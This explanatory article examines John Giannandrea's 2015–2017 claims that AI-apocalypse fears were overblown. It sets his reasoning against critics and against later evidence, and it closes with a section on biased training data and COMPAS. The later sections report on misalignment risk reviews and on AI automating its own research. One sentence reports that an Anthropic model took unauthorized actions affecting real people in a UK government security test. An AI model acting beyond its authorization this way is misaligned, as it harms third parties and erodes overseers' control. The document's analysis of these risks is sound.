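# John Giannandrea's dismissal of AI apocalypse fears as hype

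## Who John Giannandrea is and what he said about AI risk

John Giannandrea is a British software engineer who ran search and artificial intelligence (AI) at Google and, from 2018, machine learning at Apple. In September 2017, while still at Google, he told a San Francisco technology conference that he was "definitely not worried about the AI apocalypse". Fortune used the remark in its headline, *Google’s AI Chief Is ‘Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse’* (Huddleston, 2017). That autumn he also told a reporter that "the real safety question" about AI was biased data. His remarks on AI risk from 2015 to 2017 contain more argument and qualification than the headlines suggest.

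Machine learning means getting a computer to perform a task by fitting a model to examples, called training data, instead of writing out the rules. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can, and superintelligence would be AI that far exceeds people in nearly all of them. Existential risk from AI, popularly called an "AI apocalypse", is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who worry about this risk often fear that machine learning will lead to AGI, that AGI will speed up AI research and so lead to superintelligence, and that people will then fail to control it. Giannandrea objected mostly to the early part of this sequence.

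### Career to 2017

Giannandrea comes from Bridge of Allan in Scotland and studied computer science at the University of Strathclyde. The SETI Institute's *John Giannandrea* page lists him as a senior engineer from 1992 to 1994 at General Magic, an Apple spin-out that worked on early handheld assistants. He then joined Netscape, the web browser company. Rao (2015), in *Meet Google’s artificial intelligence chief*, calls him Netscape's chief technology officer, but an older press article on Softpanorama calls him chief technologist and principal engineer of the browser group, and says he worked on every Navigator release from 1994 to October 1998. The narrower title is probably right. He was chief technology officer at his next company, Tellme Networks, which built telephone services that people operated by voice.

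Giannandrea founded Metaweb in 2005 with Danny Hillis and Robert Cook, according to ERE's *Google Acquires Metaweb* (2010). Metaweb's database, Freebase, described some 12 million people, companies, films and other things, and the relations between them. Google bought the company in July 2010. Giannandrea then founded the Google team behind the Knowledge Graph, the store of facts Google uses to answer some queries directly, and later led research and machine intelligence. In February 2016 he also took over search from Amit Singhal, and Google folded its research division into search, according to Engadget's *Google's new head of search is an AI research leader* (2016). Engadget described him as a vice president at the time; by 2017 he was a senior vice president of engineering. He ran both AI and search until he left for Apple in April 2018.

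Giannandrea spent much of that career getting computers to handle speech, words and facts. He later used language as his example of what machines still could not do.

### The quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg

Giannandrea made his 2017 remarks at the end of a summer in which two of the best-known executives in technology had argued publicly about AI. In July, Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and had helped found the research organisation OpenAI, told a meeting of US state governors that AI needed regulation in advance. "By the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late," he said, as quoted by the news site Teslarati. He also called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization".

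Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, responded later that month. He said he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", called such talk "pretty irresponsible", and predicted that AI would improve people's lives in many ways within five to ten years. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". The Daily Caller News Foundation, a newswire, gives this order of events, but Huddleston puts Musk's remark first.

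Musk continued to warn about AI. He and 115 other technology leaders signed a letter urging the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, and on 4 September he tweeted that national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause" of a third world war. Neither warning depends on superintelligence, since states can build such weapons, and fight over such an advantage, with much narrower systems. Press coverage tended to group all these concerns together as fear of AI, and Giannandrea spoke in that context in September. The Star's *Google’s AI boss blasts Musk’s scare tactics on machine takeover* (2017) described researchers at Google, Facebook and elsewhere as irritated by Musk, and Giannandrea's remarks as one of the clearest criticisms of him, though Giannandrea never named Musk.

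### "Remarkably dumb": the statements of 2015

He had held the same view for at least two years. In *True Artificial Intelligence Is Still Elusive*, a 2015 essay for TIME, Giannandrea explained machine learning to general readers and then addressed speculation that researchers were close to a general intelligence. He wrote that the goal "still seems elusive" and that most experts put it decades away. His evidence was the narrowness of existing programs. One that could beat a chess grandmaster could not play tic-tac-toe, and no artificial "brain" could do most of the tasks that a four-year-old has mastered. He said this was because nobody yet understood exactly how the human brain works.

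Giannandrea also acknowledged in the essay that researchers had shown one learning program could become expert at more than one kind of task, and that this result was adding to the speculation. The result is compatible with his tic-tac-toe example, because a single learning method can master many games by starting afresh on each, without carrying anything over from one game to the next. He made that distinction explicitly the following year.

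In October 2015 Rao profiled him for Fortune. "I think computers are remarkably dumb," he told her. "A computer is like a 4-year-old child." He called language understanding and summary the "holy grail" of his field. Rao also reported that more than 100 Google teams were working with his machine-learning group, up from a handful a year earlier.

At the 2017 conference, someone asked Giannandrea about his comparison of computers with a child. He answered that AI systems were "not nearly as general purpose as a 4-year-old child", according to IBTimes UK's *Google's head of artificial intelligence is not concerned*. His TIME essay suggests that he had not lowered his opinion of computers during two years of rapid progress, since he had already written there in 2015 that machines could not do most of what a four-year-old does. The exception was his loose remark to Fortune, which put computers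 at the level of a small child without the qualifier "general" that he restored in 2017.

### Google I/O, May 2016: the technical reasons

Giannandrea gave his fullest reasons on 20 May 2016, at Google's annual developer conference. He was on a panel with Jeff Dean, who led the Google Brain research group, and Aparna Chennapragada, a director of product management. The journalist Tom Simonite moderated. Giannandrea was optimistic about the field, calling the moment an "AI spring" and citing steep falls in error rates for speech recognition and image understanding. Simonite then asked what was still missing.

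Part of the answer was that the learning systems of 2016, including deep neural networks, typically needed hundreds of thousands or millions of examples labelled with the correct answer, whereas small children learn from very few. This gap matters for any forecast of general intelligence because nobody has a million labelled examples of most things people know how to do.

He then turned to transfer learning, which means using what a model learned on one task to do another. He said engineers had to build each system for one particular task, and what it learned did not carry over to others. His example was AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind lab that had beaten a champion Go player in South Korea two months earlier. It could not play chess or tic-tac-toe. On this view, superhuman play at Go was not evidence of a general ability that might appear in other tasks.

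Language was the problem Giannandrea cared about most. He said that reading an article and writing a shorter version of it was "currently beyond the state of the art". When Simonite asked how anyone would know that the AI spring had turned to summer, Giannandrea proposed testing whether a system could translate from English to English, by reading a paragraph, taking in its meaning and writing a different paragraph that says the same thing. "If we could do that, I think I would declare summer," he said. He granted that existing translation systems already did some paraphrasing and reordering. An audience member objected that the test would demand a complete understanding of the world, including the emotional level of a text. Giannandrea agreed, and said he had picked the example because it was so hard. He expected the work to take "many, many years".

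Dean added that human experts still had to choose the right model structure for each kind of problem, one for images and another for language. He called a system that could devise its own structure "a really great open research problem". This bears on superintelligence because the idea of an AI that designs ever better AI begins with roughly that ability. Asked about the "singularity", the supposed point at which such growth runs away, Dean said he was not a big believer, because exponential curves look exponential at the beginning, "but then they run out of stuff". He also admitted that progress had surprised him. Four years earlier, he would have thought computers would be unable to write a sentence describing a picture for some time to come, but by 2016 they could.

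An audience member brought up Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and asked how much stock the panel put in such worries. Giannandrea described superintelligence as the notion "that somehow AI will beget more AI", exponentially. He said that researchers in the field did not put much stock in it and that it was "decades and decades away" from being a concern. In the same answer, he said that some researchers do think about AI safety, and that Google considered this "really important", worked with them and supported the research.

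*Scary-smart AI is still 'decades and decades' away, Google says* (2016) left that half of the answer out of its headline. The report also quoted him as saying that researchers "don't really put much thought into that", but the session transcript has "don't put much stock in that". The error changes his claim, because people can study a possibility closely and still doubt it, and he had just said that some were studying this one.

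He finished with the example of an ordinary Google product that used fairly advanced machine learning on aggregated signals to tell users when a coffee shop was likely to be busy. "That doesn't seem scary to me, right?" he said, and he described a disconnect between the hype and the everyday use of the technology.

### TechCrunch Disrupt, 19 September 2017

Sixteen months later, Frederic Lardinois interviewed him for about 21 minutes at TechCrunch Disrupt. The video is in insideHPC's *Making Computers Smarter with Google’s AI chief John Giannandrea* (2017). The press quoted a handful of sentences from the interview, but reporters cut them in different places, so the exact wording needs some care.

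Several outlets quoted Giannandrea as saying that many people were "unreasonably concerned around the rise of general AI". *Meet Apple's new SVP for ML and AI (video)* (Peters, 2018) transcribes excerpts from the recording, in which he describes the unreasonable concern as being about the "imminent arrival" of AGI and goes on to say, "I just see no evidence that we're on the cusp of this." He was disputing when AGI would arrive, but leaving out "imminent" makes him seem to dismiss the whole subject.

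Huddleston and others also shortened the most quoted sentence of the day. They kept Giannandrea's statement that the leap to supposing somebody will produce a superhuman intelligence, with all the ethical issues that would follow, was "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible". Manning, in *Google's A.I. Chief Claps Back at Elon Musk's A.I. Doomsday Predictions*, included the rest, where Giannandrea explained that "people who don't understand the technology get very concerned" when they could be looking at its positive effects. Manning also remarked that Giannandrea's preference for the positive side was unsurprising given Google's large investment in machine learning.

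Only some reports included his other qualifications. Teslarati quoted him as calling the apocalypse "perfectly reasonable to discuss" and objecting to "the belief that it's inevitable". He acknowledged that Google cared about the safety and ethics of AI. He told the audience that powerful technologies "have unintended consequences and can be used for good and evil". He also found the term "artificial intelligence" too broad and preferred "machine intelligence".

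A few weeks later, in an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Forget Killer Robots*, he put the objection more carefully. He rejected the "assumption that we will leap to some kind of super-intelligent system" that would make humans obsolete. He said he understood why people were concerned, but the idea had had "way too much airtime", and he saw "no technological basis as to why this is imminent at all". In the same interview, he named biased data as the real safety question.

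### Four claims that he ran together

These remarks on stage came across as one attitude, but they contain at least four claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

The claim Giannandrea argued for was about timing, and he put it more strongly in 2016 than in 2017. "Decades and decades away", from 2016, is a forecast that events could show to be wrong. In 2017 he said there was "no evidence that we're on the cusp", which describes the evidence at the time and could have been fair even if AGI had turned out to be close. Neither version implies that superintelligence would be safe once it came.

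His objection to inevitability is less clear, because "it" could refer to superintelligence or to the catastrophe that might follow. The later interview suggests that he meant the whole sequence, from the leap in ability to humans becoming obsolete. Denying that this is inevitable is a modest position, and Musk could have agreed with it, since asking for regulation makes little sense unless regulation can change the outcome.

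Giannandrea called it "borderline irresponsible" to talk confidently about superhuman machines, because such talk frightens listeners who have no way to check it. This criticism depends on the claim that the danger is not near. If it were near, frightening people might be the responsible thing to do.

At Disrupt, Giannandrea also spoke about what AI is for. He cited the American computing pioneer Doug Engelbart for the principle that technology should "augment the human intellect, not replace it", and gave Google's search engine as an example of a tool that makes people more productive. Better machine intelligence, he said, "need not be scary, it can augment us". These remarks describe what Google wanted to build and what AI could do, but don't predict what it will do.

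### The case at its strongest

Giannandrea never set these points out as a single argument, but together they make a better one than the headlines did. A forecast about a technology should be based on what the technology can do and on how it could get from there to the predicted result. In 2016 the best AI systems each did one thing, after training on huge numbers of examples, and could not apply what they learned to other tasks. They could not read a page and paraphrase it. Researchers regarded each of these limitations as an open problem. The runaway scenario also required AI to take over the design of AI, but human experts still chose the structure of every model by hand. Falling error rates in speech recognition, however steep, did not show how AI would get from that point to designing itself.

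If one accepts that, public alarm did some harm and little good. Legislators and the public have limited attention, and worrying about superintelligence left them less of it for systems already in use, whose faults were harming people at the time. He considered biased data the most serious of these faults. Specialists could continue long-range safety research, which he said Google supported, without anyone frightening the public. How the technology turned out would depend on the people who built and used it, which is a reason to attend to their choices now.

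Giannandrea's argument rests on the limits of particular systems, so it could be tested fairly clearly. If machines began to learn from a few examples, apply what they had learned from one task to another, and paraphrase what they read, his reasons for expecting a long wait would no longer hold, though his conclusion could still be right. On the 2016 panel, he chose paraphrasing as the sign to look for.

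## Whether superintelligence was as far off as he said

Critics could disagree with Giannandrea without believing that superintelligence was near. Musk based his case to the US governors in July 2017 on how slowly governments act. He said a regulator usually appears only after a series of bad events and years of public complaint. During such delays, car crashes, faulty drugs and bad food hurt some people but did not harm society as a whole. Musk thought AI could, so rules written afterwards would come too late.

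Musk's argument depends on how long regulation takes compared with how long remains before the danger. If superintelligence was "decades and decades away", governments could have waited some years without losing much. So Giannandrea's estimate, if reliable, is an answer to Musk.

Giannandrea's claim that superintelligence was far off does not rebut the argument made by Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, their 2016 article for MIT Technology Review, was a reply to Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had asked colleagues when superintelligence would arrive. Some 67.5% of his respondents chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Russell had chosen the same answer in the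 survey but still thought the danger needed work.

He and Dafoe warned that deploying a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives is dangerous, because it may behave unpredictably and have irreversible effects. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the problem in 1960 and nobody had solved it since, which is a reason to start working on it early. They added that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The comparison is imperfect, because climate scientists can measure how warming happens, whereas in 2016 nobody knew what a superintelligent system would look like or which research would make it safer.

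Giannandrea had partly conceded that a distant danger deserves attention when he said that Google supported safety research, since there would otherwise be little reason to fund it. The remaining dispute was over how much of this research to do and whether to alarm the public. He also thought that worried people should look at AI's benefits instead. Dafoe and Russell had already answered a similar complaint from Etzioni by arguing that nobody accuses nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity.

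They also pointed to a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had prompted much of the debate. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. That seems at odds with Giannandrea's remark that researchers did not put much stock in superintelligence, though Bostrom's question did not require runaway growth. Etzioni agreed in his reply that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, so both sides supported Giannandrea's complaint about hype on that point.

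### Yudkowsky on expert forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a different objection, to the estimate itself, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). MIRI announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), less than a month after Giannandrea spoke at Disrupt.

The title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky attributes this to people's fear of looking foolish, and argues that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected no equivalent for AGI. He thought any sign of its approach would be open to argument,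 and respected people would keep saying it was decades away.

Yudkowsky's historical examples are people who were close to a breakthrough and could not tell. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a fission chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky argued that an expert who cannot see how to do something will say "decades" whether the true wait is two years or 50, because the estimate reflects the expert's own difficulty.

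Yudkowsky listed three reasons that heads of AI laboratories typically gave for thinking AGI was far off: they did not know how to build it, current results took painful effort, and current systems were stupid in ways the public never saw. He did not name Giannandrea, but Giannandrea had given the first reason ("no technological basis") and the third ("remarkably dumb"). Yudkowsky answered the second by citing how quickly tools improve. People he asked on Twitter mostly said that one graduate student could now do in a week what the whole research community could barely do five years earlier.

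He also described asking a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to, and predicted that no system would score 80 or 90% on them in that time. The forecast held. Giannandrea had done about as well in 2016, when he named paraphrasing and said it would take "many, many years", a forecast that could also be proved wrong.

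Yudkowsky's argument weakens confident claims that superintelligence is far off but, as he acknowledged, doesn't support claims that it is near. One reader, who expected a longer wait than Yudkowsky did, replied that absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. Giannandrea was also right about the next few years when he said he saw no sign of being "on the cusp."

Yudkowsky's essay also said that people outside the leading project would be the last to know, which fits Giannandrea less well because he ran AI at one of the leading companies. In June 2017, three months before Disrupt, Google researchers introduced the transformer, a new design for neural networks, in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017). Most large language models since then have used it. Although the design came from his own company, neither he nor almost anyone else could tell how much progress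 it would lead to.

### Testing his reasons from 2016

Giannandrea had said AlphaGo could not play chess because what a system learned on one task did not carry over to another. DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver and colleagues, 2017). The program started with only the rules, played against itself and adjusted its network according to who won. Within 24 hours of training, it could beat the strongest programs at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, it won 28 and drew the rest.

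AlphaZero used the same algorithm for all three games, so engineers no longer had to build a new learning method for each. But DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. AlphaZero therefore showed that a method could be general, which Giannandrea had more or less granted in 2015, but it did not refute his point about transfer. It learned without human examples, though only because a computer can generate unlimited games and score them perfectly.

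Language models weakened his case more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a vast body of text and then tested on tasks such as translation, arithmetic and answering questions. The researchers put a few worked examples of each task into the prompt, without training the model further. With these examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly and got about 80% of three-digit sums right. It also answered close to 90% of the original Winograd schemas correctly.

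This was the kind of transfer he had said was missing, since a single round of training served many tasks. It also partly undercut his claim about examples. GPT-3 needed few examples of a new task because it had already trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime, as its developers pointed out. Children still learned from much less. For forecasting, though, the important part of his claim was that nobody has a million labelled examples of most things people can do, and GPT-3 showed a way around that by learning from ordinary text, which needs no labels.

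Giannandrea himself chose paraphrase as the marker of summer, and by that test summer arrived within six or seven years. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on people's judgements of which of two summaries was better. Readers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to those the original posters had written. It also summarised news articles nearly as well as people had, without further training on news. This was a little over four years after Giannandrea called the task "beyond the state of the art". Paraphrasing became routine for the public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when anyone could paste in a paragraph and ask for it in different words.

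It is less certain how much we can infer from this about AGI. An audience member at I/O had objected that paraphrase would require a complete understanding of the world, but the first systems that managed it plainly lacked one. Yudkowsky had written that the first impressive tasks machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, so success is evidence about the task as well as about AI. His example was chess. Paraphrase may be another, but the same systems went on to write software and solve mathematical problems, which chess programs never did.

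### Whether AI begets more AI

Giannandrea's remaining reason was that people still designed AI by hand, which made the idea "that somehow AI will beget more AI" distant. Evidence on this comes largely from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers pay professionals to do a set of tasks and record how long they take. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its success rate to the human times. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with an eight-hour horizon does not necessarily work for eight hours, and it cannot do everything a person does in a working day. The tasks are mostly software, machine learning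 and security problems with clear instructions and checkable answers.

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026, adding tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tested. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor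 of 2.3 either way.

Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were improving even on such tasks. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on test design, while it rated those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

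AI companies now use these systems in their own research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for a full automated researcher, and says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from the company's figures, that by November agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

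METR also examined non-public data at Anthropic, another leading developer. It estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

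The estimate led some forecasters to shorten their timelines considerably. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would rather keep than its entire human research staff. In August, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance of that happening before 2029.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such forecasts rest on the wrong data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google, both at an 80% success rate. The extrapolation for September gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. He had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead, and he acknowledges the objection that some of the tasks employees set may have been impossible. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to equate a week-long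 task in METR's tests with a week of a researcher's job.

Faster AI progress also need not keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of automating AI research, writes that he now expects that research to be fully automated much sooner than he did. An intelligence explosion would require each improvement in AI to produce a large enough further improvement. He has raised his estimate of that likelihood only moderately, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. Dean made a similar point on the 2016 panel when he said that exponential curves "run out of stuff". AI is already helping to produce better AI, a decade after Giannandrea said the idea was decades away from being a concern, but the exponential growth he also doubted remains unproven.

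### What forecasters expect

Researchers surveyed around the time of Giannandrea's remarks gave dates that would support his view. Yudkowsky cited a survey of 352 researchers in which one group estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years.

The milestone requires AI to outperform people in every occupation, so a single exception would delay it. The runaway scenario requires AI to automate only AI research. AI could therefore take over its own development much earlier, even if the researchers are right about their distant date. On the other hand, outperforming human workers in every occupation would still fall short of superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

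Small changes of wording can also move such answers by decades. Another group in the same survey, asked about every task instead of every occupation, said 44 years. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the gap was partly because the first group had already estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, and may have felt obliged to give a later date for "all occupations".

Recent progress gives some reason to shorten the distant dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that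 AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result favors his view, but he found that his own forecasts had also been too slow. Ajeya Cotra of METR also underestimated progress. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she considered her forecasts for software "much too conservative". However, 18 months is a short test for forecasts that reach decades ahead, and most of the progress in that period was in work that computers can check.

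### Current assessments of catastrophic risk

Giannandrea may have been wrong about what AI could do by 2026 without being wrong about catastrophe. No AI catastrophe has happened, but that counts only slightly in his favour, because Dafoe, Russell and Yudkowsky did not predict that one would have happened by now, and the danger they described begins with systems more capable than today's.

People who have looked for the danger in current models provide better evidence for him. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on behalf of METR, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and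 alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but removed nothing.

Giannandrea too inferred safety from what the machines could not do. The inference was sound in 2016, and METR's reviewers thought that it still held for models in July 2026. But it gives no assurance about more capable models, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". A low risk of catastrophe also does not mean that the models do only what they are authorised to do. Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs of a British government security test, one of its models took unauthorised actions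 that affected real people and organisations.

METR separately reviewed the danger from automated AI research, which is the closest to what Giannandrea dismissed at I/O. Anthropic had set its own early-warning threshold for this danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

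## Biased training data as the real safety problem

In 2017, Giannandrea saw biased training data as a danger that AI already posed. Shortly before a Google conference on people and AI, he told Will Knight of MIT Technology Review that "if we give these systems biased data, they will be biased". Algorithmic bias means systematic errors or differences in a system's output that disadvantage some groups of people. Giannandrea wanted developers to be open about their training data and to search it for hidden biases. If the buyer of a "black box" for supporting medical decisions doesn't know how it works or what data went into it, he said, "then I wouldn't trust it".

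Giannandrea had given a similar answer at Google I/O in May 2016, when an audience member asked about human prejudice. He agreed that it could get into machine-learning systems and said that "some issues with this kind of problem" had already appeared. He thought whether it did depended on choosing training data carefully, "particularly for supervised systems", which learn from labelled examples.

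Knight thought Giannandrea had good reason to raise the subject of bias. Google was selling machine-learning tools to many kinds of businesses through its cloud service, and had made them much easier to use than the underlying algorithms. Less experienced customers could build a biased system without noticing, so Knight wanted Google to also offer tutorials and tools for finding bias. He also thought that publishing the data and algorithms behind many of the most powerful models might not explain what the models do, because they are so complex.

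### How bias gets from records into a model

Two groups of 1,000 people released from prison might each include 200 who reoffend. If police catch half of the reoffenders in the first group and 80% in the second, perhaps because they patrol the second group's neighbourhoods more heavily, the records will show 100 reoffenders in the first group (10%) and 160 in the second (16%). The true rate is 20% in both, but a model fitted to these records will score people in the second group as 60% more likely to reoffend.

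The model in this example would be biased even if its developers had no prejudice and made no arithmetic mistakes. More data from the same police would not help, because it would show the same two rates. Developers usually test a model on records held back from training, but those records have the same distortion, so the model would pass. Deleting the group label may not work either. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, points out in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) that a model can reconstruct a deleted label from variables correlated with it, as address often is with race.

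Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University discusses how this problem arises in practice in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Courts want to know who will reoffend, but their data cover only the offenders whom police identify. She cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, tests of a tool's fairness can also mislead. In the example above, 100 of the 900 people recorded as not reoffending in the first group did reoffend, compared with 40 of 840 in the second.

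Giannandrea was therefore right that biased data can produce a biased system, but his remedy is harder than it sounds. Someone inspecting these records could not tell from the 10% and 16% figures whether the two groups behaved differently or the police treated them differently. To find the bias, they would need to know how the police had collected the data.

### COMPAS and the choice between kinds of fairness

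Knight's main example of a troubling black box was COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, which some judges used in parole decisions. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation published the year before by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that the score was biased against black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the workings secret, so the reporters tested its output.

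ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything above 4 as higher risk. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor matters.

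| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders scored as higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders scored as low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those scored as higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more often rated low risk.

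Northpointe reanalysed the data, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe's defence relied on the last row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for black and white defendants, which statisticians call predictive parity. ProPublica had instead compared the two groups' error rates, shown in the middle rows.

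Chouldechova showed that a tool generally cannot satisfy both standards when one group reoffends more often than the other. Her proof uses an identity that holds within any group:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags as high risk.

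The identity follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people the tool wrongly flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the FPR.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups, so 60% of the people it flags reoffend and it misses 30% of reoffenders. If the base rate is 0.5 in one group, the FPR is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 47%. If it is 0.4 in the other, the FPR is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 31%. People who would not reoffend are therefore wrongly flagged about 1.5 times as often in the first group. Unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly, no adjustment can remove this difference without making the PPV or the FNR unequal.

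Chouldechova calculated that to lower the false positive rate for black defendants to the white rate while keeping predictive parity, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of black reoffenders. She thought it might sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, for instance by setting a different cutoff for each group. If the gap were left alone and a high score added a year to a sentence, then at the error rates ProPublica found, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average about 11 weeks more than white defendants who would not have.

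None of this shows that COMPAS is unbiased, because the base rates come from arrests. If police in Broward County were more likely to catch black offenders, part of the difference between 51% and 39% came from policing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept over 40% more reoffenders in its data than it should have, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates in the table are therefore probably too high, but the mistake made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates at the centre of the dispute.

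The important case for Giannandrea's claim is when the records are perfect but two groups reoffend at different rates. Someone still has to decide which errors to equalise, and the training data can't determine that choice. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". She did not conclude that courts should stop using such tools, since a large body of research finds them more accurate on average than professional judgement.

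### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Two years after Giannandrea warned about black boxes in medicine, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the inner workings of one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. US health systems used this commercial program to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million Americans a year.

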